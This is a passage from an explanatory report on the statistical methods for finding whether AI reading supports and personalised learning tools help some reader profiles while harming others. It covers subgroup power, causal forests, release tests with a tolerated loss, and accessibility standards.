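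Dyslexia researchers also compare groups this way. *Improving sentence reading performance in Chinese children with developmental dyslexia* reports that visual training brought a significant improvement only for children with a visual attention span deficit, and suggests that the type of dyslexia influences the effect. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the guidance on reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers instead report the difference between the subgroup effects, with a confidence interval, and state which subgroups they chose in advance.

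Interaction tests need large samples. If a trial gives half of its N participants the support, the variance of the estimated average effect (its standard error squared) is 4σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, derive the variance of the estimated interaction, where p is the subgroup's share of participants:

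variance of the interaction = 4σ² / (p × (1 − p) × N)

Detecting a difference in effect between two reader profiles takes a larger sample than detecting an average effect of the same size. The sample must be larger by a factor of 1/(p × (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of readers in the subgroup. For a subgroup of 20%, the factor is 1/(0.2 × 0.8), or 6.25, so if 400 people are enough to detect the average effect, detecting an equally large difference between the profiles takes 2,500. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many people, or 10,000, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect.

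| Subgroup's share of participants | Sample needed if the interaction equals the average effect | Sample needed if it is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 20% | 6.25 times | 25 times |
| 7% | 15 times | 61 times |

The same factors apply when everyone reads under both conditions, although such a study needs fewer people to begin with. Researchers can lower the factor to 4 by recruiting equal numbers from each profile. In simulations by Reichmann and colleagues, fixed quotas kept the chance of detecting an interaction at the planned 80%, but researchers who use them may have to turn volunteers away once a quota is full.

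Most trials are only large enough to detect an average effect. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), Brookes and colleagues calculated that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction (a difference in effect between subgroups) of the same size. When such a trial does detect an interaction, the estimate tends to be too large. In a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers an interaction half the size of the average effect. The trial would detect it 10% of the time, and statistically significant estimates would be more than three times too large on average.

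### Telling a loss from a smaller gain

The interactions that matter most for harm are often easier to detect than the average effect because they are larger. In the 1,000-reader example, profile A gained 10 points and profile B lost 15, so the interaction was 25 points, while the average effect was 5. By the same formula, a trial would need about a quarter as many people to detect the interaction as the average gain.

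Smaller losses are much harder to confirm. Suppose profile A gains 6 points and profile B, with 20% of readers, loses 2. The average gain is 4.4 points. A trial needs about twice as many people to show that the profiles differ as it does to show the average gain, and about 24 times as many to show that profile B loses points. A trial can therefore find clear evidence that a support affects two profiles differently without establishing that it harms either one. Etkin and colleagues got this result with the Socratic chatbot.

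### Many tests, one false finding

A researcher who measures five reading skills and four outcomes can run 20 interaction tests. If the support affects everyone equally, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reading skills overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

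A low p-value offers little protection against false findings when researchers can test many traits. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* describes a trial in which the benefit of neck artery surgery seemed to depend on the patient's month of birth (p < 0.001). Nobody believed it, but people might have believed an equally strong result for a more plausible trait.

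The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must reach p < 0.0025, which requires about 1.9 times as many participants for the same chance of detecting a real interaction. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Few trials use any correction. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) found that only one of 379 cancer trials reporting subgroup results used a correction, and only 17% reported interaction tests.

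Testing one or two traits chosen beforehand reduces statistical power less than testing 20 and correcting for the number of tests, but researchers who choose badly will miss a loss that depends on some other trait.

### Searching for groups nobody named

A causal forest looks for subgroups without a prior list. It needs each participant's outcome, whether they had the support, and a set of traits measured beforehand. The forest consists of many causal trees, which *Utilising causal inference methods to estimate effects and strategise interventions* describes. For each tree, the program:

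- randomly divides the participants into two halves;
- uses the first half to find splits, such as a decoding score above or below 80, that make the effects on either side as different as possible;
- sorts the second half by the same splits and estimates the effect in each resulting group from those people alone.

The second half is a safeguard because its members had no influence on where the splits fell. If a split only fitted chance patterns in the first half, it should show little difference in the second. Averaging over many trees then gives a predicted average effect for each combination of traits.

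*Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026) used a forest of 1,000 trees to study which students benefited from intensified English classes, based on school records. The average predicted effect was a gain of about 0.064 standard deviations. Effects that vary between students are harder to estimate than one common effect, so the forest's results were more uncertain. The schools also didn't assign students to the classes at random, so apparent differences in benefit could partly reflect who enrolled.

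A search for the group that a treatment harms most will nearly always return one, and will usually overestimate the harm, because it picks groups whose results happen to look bad. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, measured it in simulated trials of a treatment that helped most patients and had no average effect on about one in eight. Three search methods, with deliberately permissive settings, flagged a subgroup as harmed in 66%, 70% and, for a causal forest, 98% of trials. The estimated risk in those subgroups, relative to no treatment, was 57% to 63% too high.

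León and Anderson reduce this bias by perturbing the data thousands of times, choosing the worst group again each time, and recording how much worse it looks than it should. Subtracting that amount brought the average error to within 10% of the true value. But the correction only adjusts the size of the reported harm, so the methods still flagged subgroups as harmed just as often. To find out whether the harm to a group is real, researchers need to fix the group's definition and test it on people whose data weren't used in the search.

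Researchers can check a whole set of predictions in a similar way. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) compares the average predicted effect for a group with the effect a randomised experiment measured for that group. If a forest predicts a gain of 4 points for readers with weak working memory and the experiment measures a loss of 1 point, the forest is wrong about that group, even if it predicts well overall.

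### Clusters of errors

Developers of AI systems use related methods to find hidden clusters of errors, which they call error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice as a coherent set of examples on which a model's average loss exceeds its overall average by a chosen margin. Finding one requires examples the model was not trained on. Early methods sorted errors by recorded labels. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), later ones such as Domino and Spotlight group examples close together in a model's internal representation, so they can find clusters that nobody labelled. A person then has to check what the examples have in common. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced this work by choosing which examples to show the person, and did well on several slices with only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

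*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure with two safeguards against chance patterns. JANUS starts with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question requires several steps, and compares error rates with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. Any property that stands out must also show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, on examples the researchers had set aside. In one set of simulations with no real patterns, the first stage produced a false finding 23% of the time, and the check on the set-aside examples cut that to 8.5%.

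These safeguards also make small tests miss real problems. In simulations with 80 examples for the search and 80 for the check, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates only 8.7% of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 points before JANUS confirmed it 80% of the time.

An error search has the same weakness as worst-group training when used to find harm. Readers with profile B answered 70% of questions wrongly without the support, so the search could flag them even if the support helped them a lot.

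### Checking predictions within groups

Some reading and teaching software predicts how well a person will do and adapts to the prediction. Such predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of success do succeed. They can be calibrated overall but too high for one group and too low for another. Multicalibration requires them to also be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups.

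The basic method uses people's traits to find a group and a range of predictions where the predictions don't match the actual outcomes. It shifts those predictions and repeats until no large mismatch remains. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues say they think companies have rarely used such methods partly because someone had to list the subgroups by hand, which their own method doesn't require. Small subgroups are again a problem. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) warns that measures of multicalibration are mostly noise unless they allow for how uncertain each subgroup's result is. A developer should also check the adjusted predictions on held-out data, since the procedure can fit chance errors.

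### A mathematics tutor and weak readers

Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, looked for this problem in MATHia, a mathematics tutor used in American schools. MATHia gives students practice on a skill until its learner model, Bayesian knowledge tracing, estimates that they have mastered it. The model updates its estimate after each problem. It allows for lucky guesses and careless slips, but has no measure of reading ability.

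The data covered 8,549 students over two school years. Stinar and colleagues used software to estimate reading ability from each student's first few interactions with the tutor, including wrong answers and requests for hints. They classed roughly the lowest quarter as "emerging readers", whom this report calls weak readers. The label is not a diagnosis, and the group may include students who were still learning English.

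The model was unbiased by one common measure, since the typical size of its errors, ignoring their direction, did not differ significantly between weak readers and other students in either year. Its average predictions were less reassuring. A student counted as successful if their first attempt was correct and they had not asked for a hint.

| Students | Actual success rate | Average prediction | Error |
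|---|---|---|---|
| Weak readers, 2021–22 | 68.7% | 70.8% | +2.1 points |
| Other students, 2021–22 | 77.6% | 75.2% | −2.4 points |
| Weak readers, 2022–23 | 67.3% | 67.9% | +0.6 points |
| Other students, 2022–23 | 74.8% | 73.3% | −1.5 points |

The model overestimated weak readers and underestimated the others. A measure that ignores the direction of an error counts the two errors as equal, so it showed no difference between the groups. In the first year, the predictions for the two groups differed by 4.4 points, about half the real gap of 8.9.

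Some skills had much larger gaps. On "apply exponent" the model predicted success for weak readers 26 points less often than for other students, while on "geometric transform" the gap was under one point. Stinar and colleagues describe 36 of the 50 skills as biased against weak readers by this measure. But a lower prediction is an error only if it is below the students' actual success rate, and weak readers did succeed less often. The gaps are a good way to find skills where reading may interfere with mathematics, but they don't show that the model's predictions were wrong.

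Overestimating a student could end their practice too soon, and underestimating one could waste their time. The study provides direct evidence of prediction errors in opposite directions, but it didn't measure whether they had either effect, so harm to learning is only a possibility.

Reweighting the training data, so that neither group's results counted too much, made almost no difference. Reweighting also failed in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested four newer learner models based on neural networks. On a large set of mathematics answers, all four were worse at predicting the results of students from poorer families, and the most accurate model had the largest gap.

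### Testing one reader many times

To estimate the effect on a single person, which none of these methods does, researchers can run an n-of-1 trial with each reader. The reader gets many passages, and researchers choose at random which ones come with the support. It is hard, though, to separate lasting differences between readers from ordinary variation between readings.

Partial pooling does this by calculating how much weight to give each person's own results and how much to give everyone else's. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe it as a compromise between giving everyone the same estimate and treating each person in isolation. In the simplest case:

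estimated effect = w × the person's own average difference + (1 − w) × the group's average effect

w = V / (V + E/n)

V is the variance of the true effects between people, E is the variance due to chance in one pair of readings, and n is the number of pairs. In this invented example, a support speeds people up by 5 words per minute on average. The true effects have a standard deviation of 10 (V = 100), and the chance differences have a standard deviation of 30 (E = 900). The table is for a reader who averages 15 words per minute slower with the support.

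| Pairs of readings | Weight on the reader's own results | Estimated effect | Probability that the support slows this reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +3 words per minute | 38% |
| 9 | 50% | −5 | 76% |
| 36 | 80% | −11 | 99% |

After one pair of readings, the best guess is still that the support helps this person. After 36, a loss is almost certain.

Researchers can estimate E from how much each person's results vary from pair to pair. With nine pairs each, chance alone would give people's average differences a variance of 900/9, or 100. If the observed variance is 200, the remaining 100 is real variation between readers. With only one pair per person, researchers can't separate real variation from chance.

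The same model estimates how many readers the support slows in the long run. If the effects follow a bell curve with a true average of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the share is about 31%. A between-group trial gives only wide bounds on this share, while the model gives a single estimate that depends on the bell-curve assumption. Counting the readers who were slower with support over their nine pairs would give about 36%, because chance pushes some results below zero. Counting the pooled estimates below zero would give only 24%, because pooling pulls them towards the average.

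That pull can hide harm to readers with a rare profile. If most people gain, partial pooling moves the estimate for a reader with profile B towards a gain that people with that profile don't have. Researchers can reduce the problem by pooling each person's estimate towards the average for their own profile, if they have measured readers' profiles.

Comprehension takes far more testing to measure than speed does. In the newspaper experiment by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, readers answered 27 questions on each version. For someone who normally gets 80% right, chance alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. If true effects varied between readers with a standard deviation of 5 points, a reader's own results would get a weight of only about 17% in estimating the effect on that reader. Raising the weight to half would take 128 questions per version.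 Reading software could collect enough data on speed far more easily by recording it on every page.

### Who is missing from the data

A trial's results can miss harm if the readers who were harmed drop out. Suppose 100 readers try a support. The 20 who do worst lose an average of 20 points and quit, while the other 80 gain an average of 2. A researcher who analyses only those who finished would report a 2-point gain, but the average for all 100 is a loss of 2.4. Researchers should therefore report how many people dropped out from each condition and profile, and test those who stop using a support, if they agree. A higher dropout rate in one profile is a warning sign even if the remaining readers' scores look good.

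A trial that recruits by diagnosis leaves out undiagnosed readers, and some may end up in the comparison group as typical readers, which makes readers with and without dyslexia look more alike than they are. Testing everyone's word reading, whatever their diagnosis, solves both problems. The LARF trial partly addressed them by admitting people who strongly suspected they had dyslexia.

Other people are missing because researchers exclude them. *What causes dyslexia?* (Werth, 2019) describes dyslexia as poor reading that isn't explained by a low IQ or a sensory, neurological or psychiatric condition. A trial that selects children by this description can't show how a tool affects a child who has both dyslexia and hearing loss.

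Subgroup results leave out participants whose group is unknown. In the larger dataset that Dang and colleagues used, the test set had 23,795 students, but only 6,787 of them (29%) had their family's poverty status on record. If schools keep these records more carefully for some students than for others, the students with records may not represent the rest.

### Why subgroup findings often fail to replicate

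Sceptics have good evidence that most claims about subgroups are unreliable. In the cancer trials, Sherry and colleagues counted 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in different patients, and rated none highly credible. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of sub group claims* (2017) examined 117 claims from the abstracts of medical trials. Only 46 had support in the trial's own data. Researchers had tried to confirm five of these, and none of the attempts found a significant interaction.

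Subgroup findings are particularly unreliable when a trial shows no overall effect. *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, an article on heart-failure trials, reports that such findings typically don't replicate, even when the researchers chose the subgroups in advance. The crossover in the e-reader experiment is a finding of this kind, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the crossing point.

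But ignoring subgroups whenever the average effect is zero would miss every case in which gains and losses cancel. Failed replications are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each of the five follow-up attempts had a 29% chance of detecting a real interaction, all five would fail 18% of the time even if all the original findings were true. A trial does not show that a support is safe for everyone by finding no significant interaction, or that it harms someone by finding an unexpected one.

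Solving both problems requires larger samples and predictions made in advance. Researchers can register the trait, the outcome and the expected direction, then test the prediction on new readers. They can also combine interaction estimates from several trials of similar supports, which *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (2025) recommends for detecting differences that single trials miss. The expertise reversal effect was still present when researchers combined 60 studies, so differences of this kind can be reliable. If a profile makes up 20% of readers, seven trials that were each just large enough to detect the average effect would together have enough people to detect an interaction of the same size, as long as all seven measured the profile the same way.

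## Personalised settings, reader choice and release tests

Once trials have established that two profiles respond differently, a developer still has to decide which setting each person gets. In the earlier example, everyone got the same setting, so the developer had to choose between L, which had the higher average gain, and M, which harmed neither profile. Software can instead give L to readers with profile A and M to readers with profile B. If it identifies every reader's profile correctly, A gains 6 points and B gains 2, so the average gain is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 points. The average is 4.0 if everyone gets L and 2.8 if everyone gets M.

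Real matching makes mistakes. If the software gives a share e of each profile the wrong setting, the average changes are:

- profile A: 6 − 3e
- profile B: 2 − 6e
- everyone: 5.2 − 3.6e

| Share given the wrong setting | Profile A | Profile B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +6.0 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| 20% | +5.4 | +0.8 | +4.5 |
| 33% | +5.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| 40% | +4.8 | −0.4 | +3.8 |

Readers in profile B lose on average once the software mismatches more than a third of them. With these figures, matching also stops beating L for everyone at that point.

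At an error rate of 20%, 40 of the 200 readers with profile B get L and lose four points each, even though both profiles still gain on average. The software has recorded them as profile A, so results broken down by labelled profile don't show their losses, as in the earlier screening example.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in severity. A reader with profile A who gets M still gains three points, while a reader with profile B who gets L ends up worse off than with the original text. It therefore makes sense to give L only to readers whose test results clearly indicate profile A. Suppose a stricter cut-off reduces the error rate for profile B to 5% but raises it to 40% for profile A. The average gain falls from 4.5 to 4.2 points, but the number of profile B readers who get L falls from 40 to 10.

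### When personalisation makes a group worse off

Personalising a medical model can make it more accurate on average but less accurate for some patients. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding age and sex to the model cut its overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30, and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60.

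One cause they describe is a model that is too simple. It may adjust separately for sex and age, and give wrong results for people when the combination matters. A reading tool that adjusted separately for weak decoding and weak working memory could fail someone who has both.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using personal information fairly. Each group must do at least as well with its personalised version as with a generic one, and at least as well as it would with the version meant for any other group. Perfect matching of L and M meets both conditions. A developer can check the first condition by building a generic version and comparing each group's results with the two versions.

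That comparison needs a lot of data. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether personalisation improves every group's accuracy by at least one percentage point. With 100 people divided by a single yes/no trait, even the best possible test can be wrong more than 40% of the time in the worst case, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By the paper's formula, reducing the worst-case error rate to 25% requires at least 11,000 people in each group. For a five-point improvement, the minimum is about 440. Cornelis and colleagues point out that personalisation may bring a real benefit that nobody can reliably prove.

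### Adaptive tools tested so far

A fair test of an adaptive tool compares it with the best fixed setting, because plain text is easier to beat. The research on Swinburne's reading platform, gaze-aware assistants and level-controlled simplification has not shown that any of them beats a good fixed setting for readers with dyslexia.

Researchers at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia built an AI reading platform after a user study in which no single feature improved reading for everyone. The platform offers AI summaries, simplified explanations, glossaries, mind maps, reading rulers and adjustable visual settings (Lagonsin, 2026, *Swinburne AI reading tool boosts support for dyslexia*). The researchers say users understood more and felt more confident, especially with complex texts, and relied less on text-to-speech.

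Lagonsin gives no sample size, no scores and no comparison with a fixed version. Any improvement over plain text could have come from a good summary that helped nearly all users without tailoring. The finding that no feature helped everyone is also ambiguous, because a feature may have harmed the users it didn't help or had no effect on them. Members of the team also wrote *DysLexLens* (Rezazadegan, Kia and colleagues, 2026) that same month, but it describes a different project, a system that uses language models to analyse Reddit discussions about dyslexia and AI.

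A gaze-aware assistant uses eye tracking to work out where a reader had trouble. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 36 adults, who were not recruited for dyslexia. Participants read a passage wearing eye-tracking glasses, and every half-second GPT-4.1 noted the word or object they were looking at. After they finished, the model searched these notes for signs of difficulty, and a voice assistant offered help. Each participant also read another passage and then used an assistant that had only the text.

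Participants answered 96.3% of the recall questions correctly with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% with the other assistant (95% interval for the difference 1.3 to 13.5 points). There were only three recall questions per passage, so the difference is eight more correct answers across all 36 people. Scores on definitions and on deeper understanding did not clearly differ. Both assistants adapted their help to the reader or the text, and Danry and colleagues did not compare them with a fixed support.

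Some participants complained that the assistant had mistaken rereading for confusion. One said that the parts they had reread were the ones they understood best. The assistant could often make this mistake with people with dyslexia, who may look back because of crowding or slow decoding and then receive an explanation of an idea they already understood. In pilot sessions, the assistant also frustrated people by interrupting them while they read, even when it had correctly identified the problem.

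Level-controlled simplification lets someone choose how difficult a rewritten text should be. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) asked language models to use only words that a second-language learner at a given level should know. At the easiest English level, only 45.1% of the main vocabulary in GPT-5.2's rewrites was suitable for that level, compared with about 20% in the originals. Jeong and colleagues trained a much smaller model that did better. They ran GPT-5.2 without step-by-step reasoning, and newer models may also do better.

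In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) trained models to rewrite sentences to a chosen readability score. The rewrites tended to be simpler than the original but harder than the target, and some models copied the sentence unchanged. Even a perfect match between reader and setting fails if the model doesn't produce text at the chosen level.

The best evidence for matching support to the reader comes from teaching. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Adaptation Based on Dyslexia Type*, Alghabban and Hendley (2022) randomly assigned 47 Arabic-speaking girls with dyslexia, aged about ten, to two versions of a word-training program. One version gave each girl exercises for her own type of dyslexia and reading skill, while the other gave everyone a mixture of all the exercises. Both groups had six half-hour sessions.

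| Average gain, out of 10 words | Matched exercises | Mixed exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Taught words, straight after training | 3.61 | 1.29 |
| Taught words, two weeks later | 3.96 | 1.33 |
| Untaught words, straight after training | 2.96 | 0.54 |
| Untaught words, two weeks later | 3.61 | 0.63 |

These are large differences, and neither the girls nor the experimenter knew who had which version. But the girls who had the mixed exercises spent much of their time on problems they didn't have, so the result may show only that more relevant practice works better than less. A support that changes the page doesn't use up practice time. Alghabban and Hendley also excluded children with more than one type of dyslexia, who would be the hardest to match.

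### Letting readers choose

Readers who choose their own settings are also matching support to a profile, and they know things a screening test doesn't measure, such as how tired they are and why they are reading. *Tailoring AI-Driven Reading Scaffolds to the Distinct Needs of Neurodiverse Learners* recommends, based on a small pictogram study, that learners or their therapists be able to adjust the amount of support. *Beyond Simplification* draws on interviews with 20 adults who reported difficulties related to dyslexia, and one of the main themes was that over-simplified text felt patronising.

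Choice also has value apart from test scores. A reader may accept a lower score to read an author's own words, even if they take longer, or to use a slower setting that is less tiring.

But a reader who wants to understand more may pick a setting that makes them understand less. If more than a third of the readers with profile B chose L, perhaps because it looked better, readers with that profile would be worse off on average, just as they would if software had made the same mistakes. A text can feel easier without being better understood, as happened in parts of the Google trial. People can also fail to notice a benefit. Users of the gaze-aware assistant recalled more, but their ratings of their own understanding rose no more than with the text-only assistant.

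Readers' ratings and test scores can also disagree without either being wrong. *On the Role of Font Formats in Building Efficient Web Applications* (2023) summarises an experiment in which line spacing had no significant effect on measured legibility, but participants felt that very tight and very wide spacing made reading harder. They may have noticed extra effort that the objective measure did not capture.

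Software could help people choose settings by showing them their own results. *AdaptiFont* (2021) describes a system that generates fonts and uses a person's measured reading speed to search for one that suits them. Such a tool should also check comprehension and show how uncertain the results are.

Many people will never open the settings menu. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) cites earlier research showing that users tend to keep defaults to save effort. Suppose only 30% of the people who would benefit from switching do so, and nobody else switches. If L is the default, the average gain is 4.4 points, but 140 of the 200 readers with profile B stay on a setting that harms them. If M is the default, the average gain is 3.5 points and neither profile loses. The choice of default therefore matters a great deal, even when everyone can choose any setting.

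### What a tool needs to know about its user

Personalisation usually requires personal information, and some people don't want to tell a school, an employer or a software company that they have dyslexia. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) presents systems that let people decide whether to provide such information after seeing how much it should improve their results. Providing it must improve a person's expected results, and people who decline must do at least as well as they would with a generic model.

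An invented example has 101 people in four groups, defined by age and sex. A generic model misclassifies 50 of them. A personalised model imposed on everyone misclassifies 24, all of them older women whom the generic model had classified correctly. If the older women can keep the generic model, there are no errors. This result depends on each group knowing which model is better for it. For a reading tool, that would require reliable results for each reader profile.

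A developer might guess the missing information, for instance by inferring dyslexia from someone's reading speed. Joren and colleagues warn that guessing can leave people who opt out with worse results than the generic model would give them, even if the guess is right. Guessing also makes opting out fairly pointless.

Reading tools can often work without knowing a reader's diagnosis, which is a poor guide to their profile anyway. An app can offer wider spacing without asking why someone wants it, and it can keep the results of a short reading test on the person's own device.

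Gaze data is harder to protect. The glasses in the experiment by Danry and colleagues track the wearer's eyes and film whatever the wearer is facing, and the system sends the images to a language model for analysis. Danry and colleagues also cite research in which observers judged people's preferences, confidence and task performance from gaze recordings with better-than-chance accuracy. An employer who bought such a tool to help staff read could learn much more about them than where they struggled with a document.

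### A release test with a tolerated loss

Before releasing a setting, a developer can decide the largest average loss it would accept for any reader profile, then require evidence that the true loss is smaller. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. It differs from the common practice of releasing a product because a trial found no significant harm. Under that practice, a harmful product is more likely to be released if its trial was small, because small trials are more likely to miss real harm.

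Suppose the tolerated loss is 2 points. Readers with one profile are tested with and without the support, and the differences between their two scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average difference is 10 divided by the square root of the number of readers. The setting passes if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is above −2:

estimated effect − 1.645 × standard error > −2

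With 100 readers, the standard error is 1 point. If the estimated effect is +0.5, the lower limit is 0.5 − 1.645, or about −1.1, so the setting passes. With 25 readers, the standard error is 2 points and the lower limit is about −2.8, so the same estimate fails. Twenty-five readers are too few to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, so the failure doesn't show that the setting does harm.

| Readers tested in the profile | Lower limit if the estimate is +0.5 | Result | Chance of passing if the true effect is zero |
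|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −2.8 | Fails | 26% |
| 100 | −1.1 | Passes | 64% |
| 155 | −0.8 | Passes | 80% |

If the trial with 25 readers had found an average loss of 3 points, that loss would not have been statistically significant. A developer who looked only for significant harm could then have released the setting, even though the best estimate of the loss exceeded the limit.

Requiring every profile to pass makes the test stricter. If a setting has no effect on any of five profiles and the developer tests 155 readers from each, each profile has an 80% chance of passing, but all five will pass only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). For an 80% chance that all five pass, the developer needs about 280 readers per profile. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a setting that lowers any profile's score by 2 points or more still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

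The test checks the average effect in a profile, not the effect on each reader. Suppose the true average effect is +0.5, half of the variance in the differences reflects lasting differences between readers, and individual effects follow a bell curve. About 36% of readers in a profile that passed would then lose more than 2 points.

Small losses can also add up over time. A developer who compares each update only with the previous version could miss a 10-point drop in a profile's scores after five updates that each lower them by 2 points. Developers should therefore compare every version with the original text.

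### Rules for a tool in use

The Inclusive Design Research Centre, a Canadian group that works on technology for people with disabilities, recommends reporting accuracy for the worst-served subgroup as well as the average. For a reading tool, the report should show how each reader profile's results differ from those with the original text, along with the number of readers tested and the uncertainty. Developers should choose the profiles in advance.

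A setting that fails the test for any profile can still be available for readers to turn on themselves. The tool should show them which readers the setting has been shown to help and where evidence is missing. It should also let them return with one tap to the same place in the original text, since a reader who has to search for it may not bother to check a doubtful sentence.

That safeguard works only if people notice an error, and someone reading a rewrite usually can't see what it left out. So developers need to prevent some errors before readers see the text. DFT-GEN, the system in *Beyond Simplification*, replaces quotations, dates, numbers and exam labels with placeholders before it rewrites a passage, then puts the originals back. A second step checks that the meaning hasn't changed. If a rewrite still fails after two attempts to repair it, the system flags it for a person to review.

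People should also be able to get human help. The Inclusive Design Research Centre gives the example of a company that introduces automatic captions and stops paying for human captioners, which leaves deaf employees less able to follow meetings than before. A school could make the same mistake by ending one-to-one reading help after buying a tool that raised its average score.

Monitoring is necessary because the users and the tool both change. An update to the underlying language model can alter every rewrite without any visible change to the settings. With users' permission, a developer could show the original text on a random tenth of pages and keep comparing the results with those from rewritten pages. Complaints also help, but readers won't report errors they can't detect.

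Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Testing one profile for harm every month at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool harms nobody. A developer who finds apparent harm should make the setting opt-in while testing it on new data.

### The cost to the majority

Strict rules can keep a useful support from most readers. If a school can use only one setting and rejects L to protect profile B, 800 readers miss out on three points each. Rare profiles also make testing expensive. A developer recruiting at random would need about 3,100 people to find 155 readers from a profile that makes up 5% of users. A small company may be unable to afford that, and its tool might have helped thousands of readers in the meantime.

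A rule about defaults need not limit what is available. Readers with profile A can still turn on L and gain six points. A developer without enough data can start with a limited, opt-in release and use the results to complete the test. A tolerated-loss rule also doesn't require equal results. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that methods for equalising performance may work by worsening results for groups that a model serves well. Under a tolerated-loss rule, profile A can gain as much as possible, provided that profile B loses no more than the limit.

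These replies are weaker when few people change the default, and they don't help with a printed exam that has to be the same for everyone. The decision then depends on how much worse it is to cause a loss than to withhold a gain. With L, 800 readers gain six points each and 200 lose four. With M, the 800 gain three and the 200 gain two. M is better only if a point lost counts more than two and a half times as much as a point gained. People can reasonably disagree about that weight, but a school that introduces L because of its average score has in effect chosen a weight below two and a half.

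### Standards and law

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a national standard, covers several of these rules. The organization's *Summary of standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025) lists among its aims equitable benefits for people with disabilities and choices "including the choice not to use AI". It also has sections on offering other options, handling complaints, reviewing AI systems and keeping disability data safe.

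*Canada Releases New National Standard for Accessible and Equitable AI Systems* (Werner, 2025) describes the standard as voluntary. Contracts could still make it binding. In *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Baker Botts expects that federal bodies and many private buyers may make the standard's requirements a condition of purchase. The firm tells developers to expect requests for performance figures broken down by group and for human alternatives. A school board could ask for results by reader profile before buying a tool, even if no law required them.

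The chair of the committee that wrote the standard also directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre, so the centre's advice is not independent of the standard. The centre's page on the standard calls it urgent because people with disabilities are so diverse and AI systems favour statistical averages. The page also describes it as a high-level framework for more detailed parts to come, because needs and uses are still changing. A buyer who wants a limit such as 2 points per profile should write it into the contract.

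Joren and colleagues note that rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation often require websites to explain how they will use personal data and to let people refuse to provide it. In other settings, they write, people usually can't withhold the information that a personalised model uses, or find out whether providing it would improve their results.
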